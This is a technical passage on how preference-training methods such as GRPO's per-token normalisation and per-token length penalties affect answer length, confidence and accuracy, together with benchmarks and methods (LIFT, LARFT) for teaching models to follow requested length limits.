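GRPO, the algorithm in the Qwen experiments, also has a length effect in its loss. The original version divides each answer's advantage (its score relative to the group's average) by the answer's number of tokens. If two bad answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly.

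Among good answers, the same division favours short ones, because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly. The net effect on average length depends on which answers fail and how often. The two effects may partly offset each other in chat training, where every group contains answers above and below its average. The Qwen experiments rescaled rewards by length, so they don't isolate the effect of this divisor.

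A length control in GRPO can shorten answers as intended but also make them worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The penalty made answers shorter but more overconfident, and it lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't change with the penalty, so the loss would not have shown up in an evaluation that used only MMLU.

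*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and finds that none has enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias rather than shifting it to another feature. To show this, developers would have to measure confidence, agreement with mistaken users and accuracy in the trained policy's answers, as well as average length and win rate.

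### Obeying a requested length

Length-instruction training teaches a model to keep to a limit that the user states, rather than to write shorter answers in general. A 200-word answer that is right for one prompt can be wrong for another that asks for at most 50 words. A fixed penalty per token can't teach this distinction, because it stays the same whatever the user asks for.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds length limits to the prompts of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench to test whether models follow them. On the AlpacaEval version, GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49% of the time and GPT-4o 39% of the time. Its training method, LIFT, also adds length instructions to the training prompts, so that whether an answer keeps to the limit can affect which answer is preferred. The baselines are standard DPO and R-DPO.

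*LARFT* (2026) combines reinforcement learning on requested lengths with exercises that teach the model to recognize how long its own answers are. Across four base models, it scored an average of 20.9 points higher than existing methods on three length-instruction benchmarks, while scores on four general benchmarks fell by 1.45 points.

A model that obeys length limits perfectly may still write 400 words when the user doesn't mention length, so these scores are weak evidence of how long its answers are in ordinary chat. But the ability to follow limits could make evaluation easier. If the starting model and the preference-trained model can both write 150 words on request, judges can compare them at nearly equal length, and researchers don't need a regression to estimate the result.
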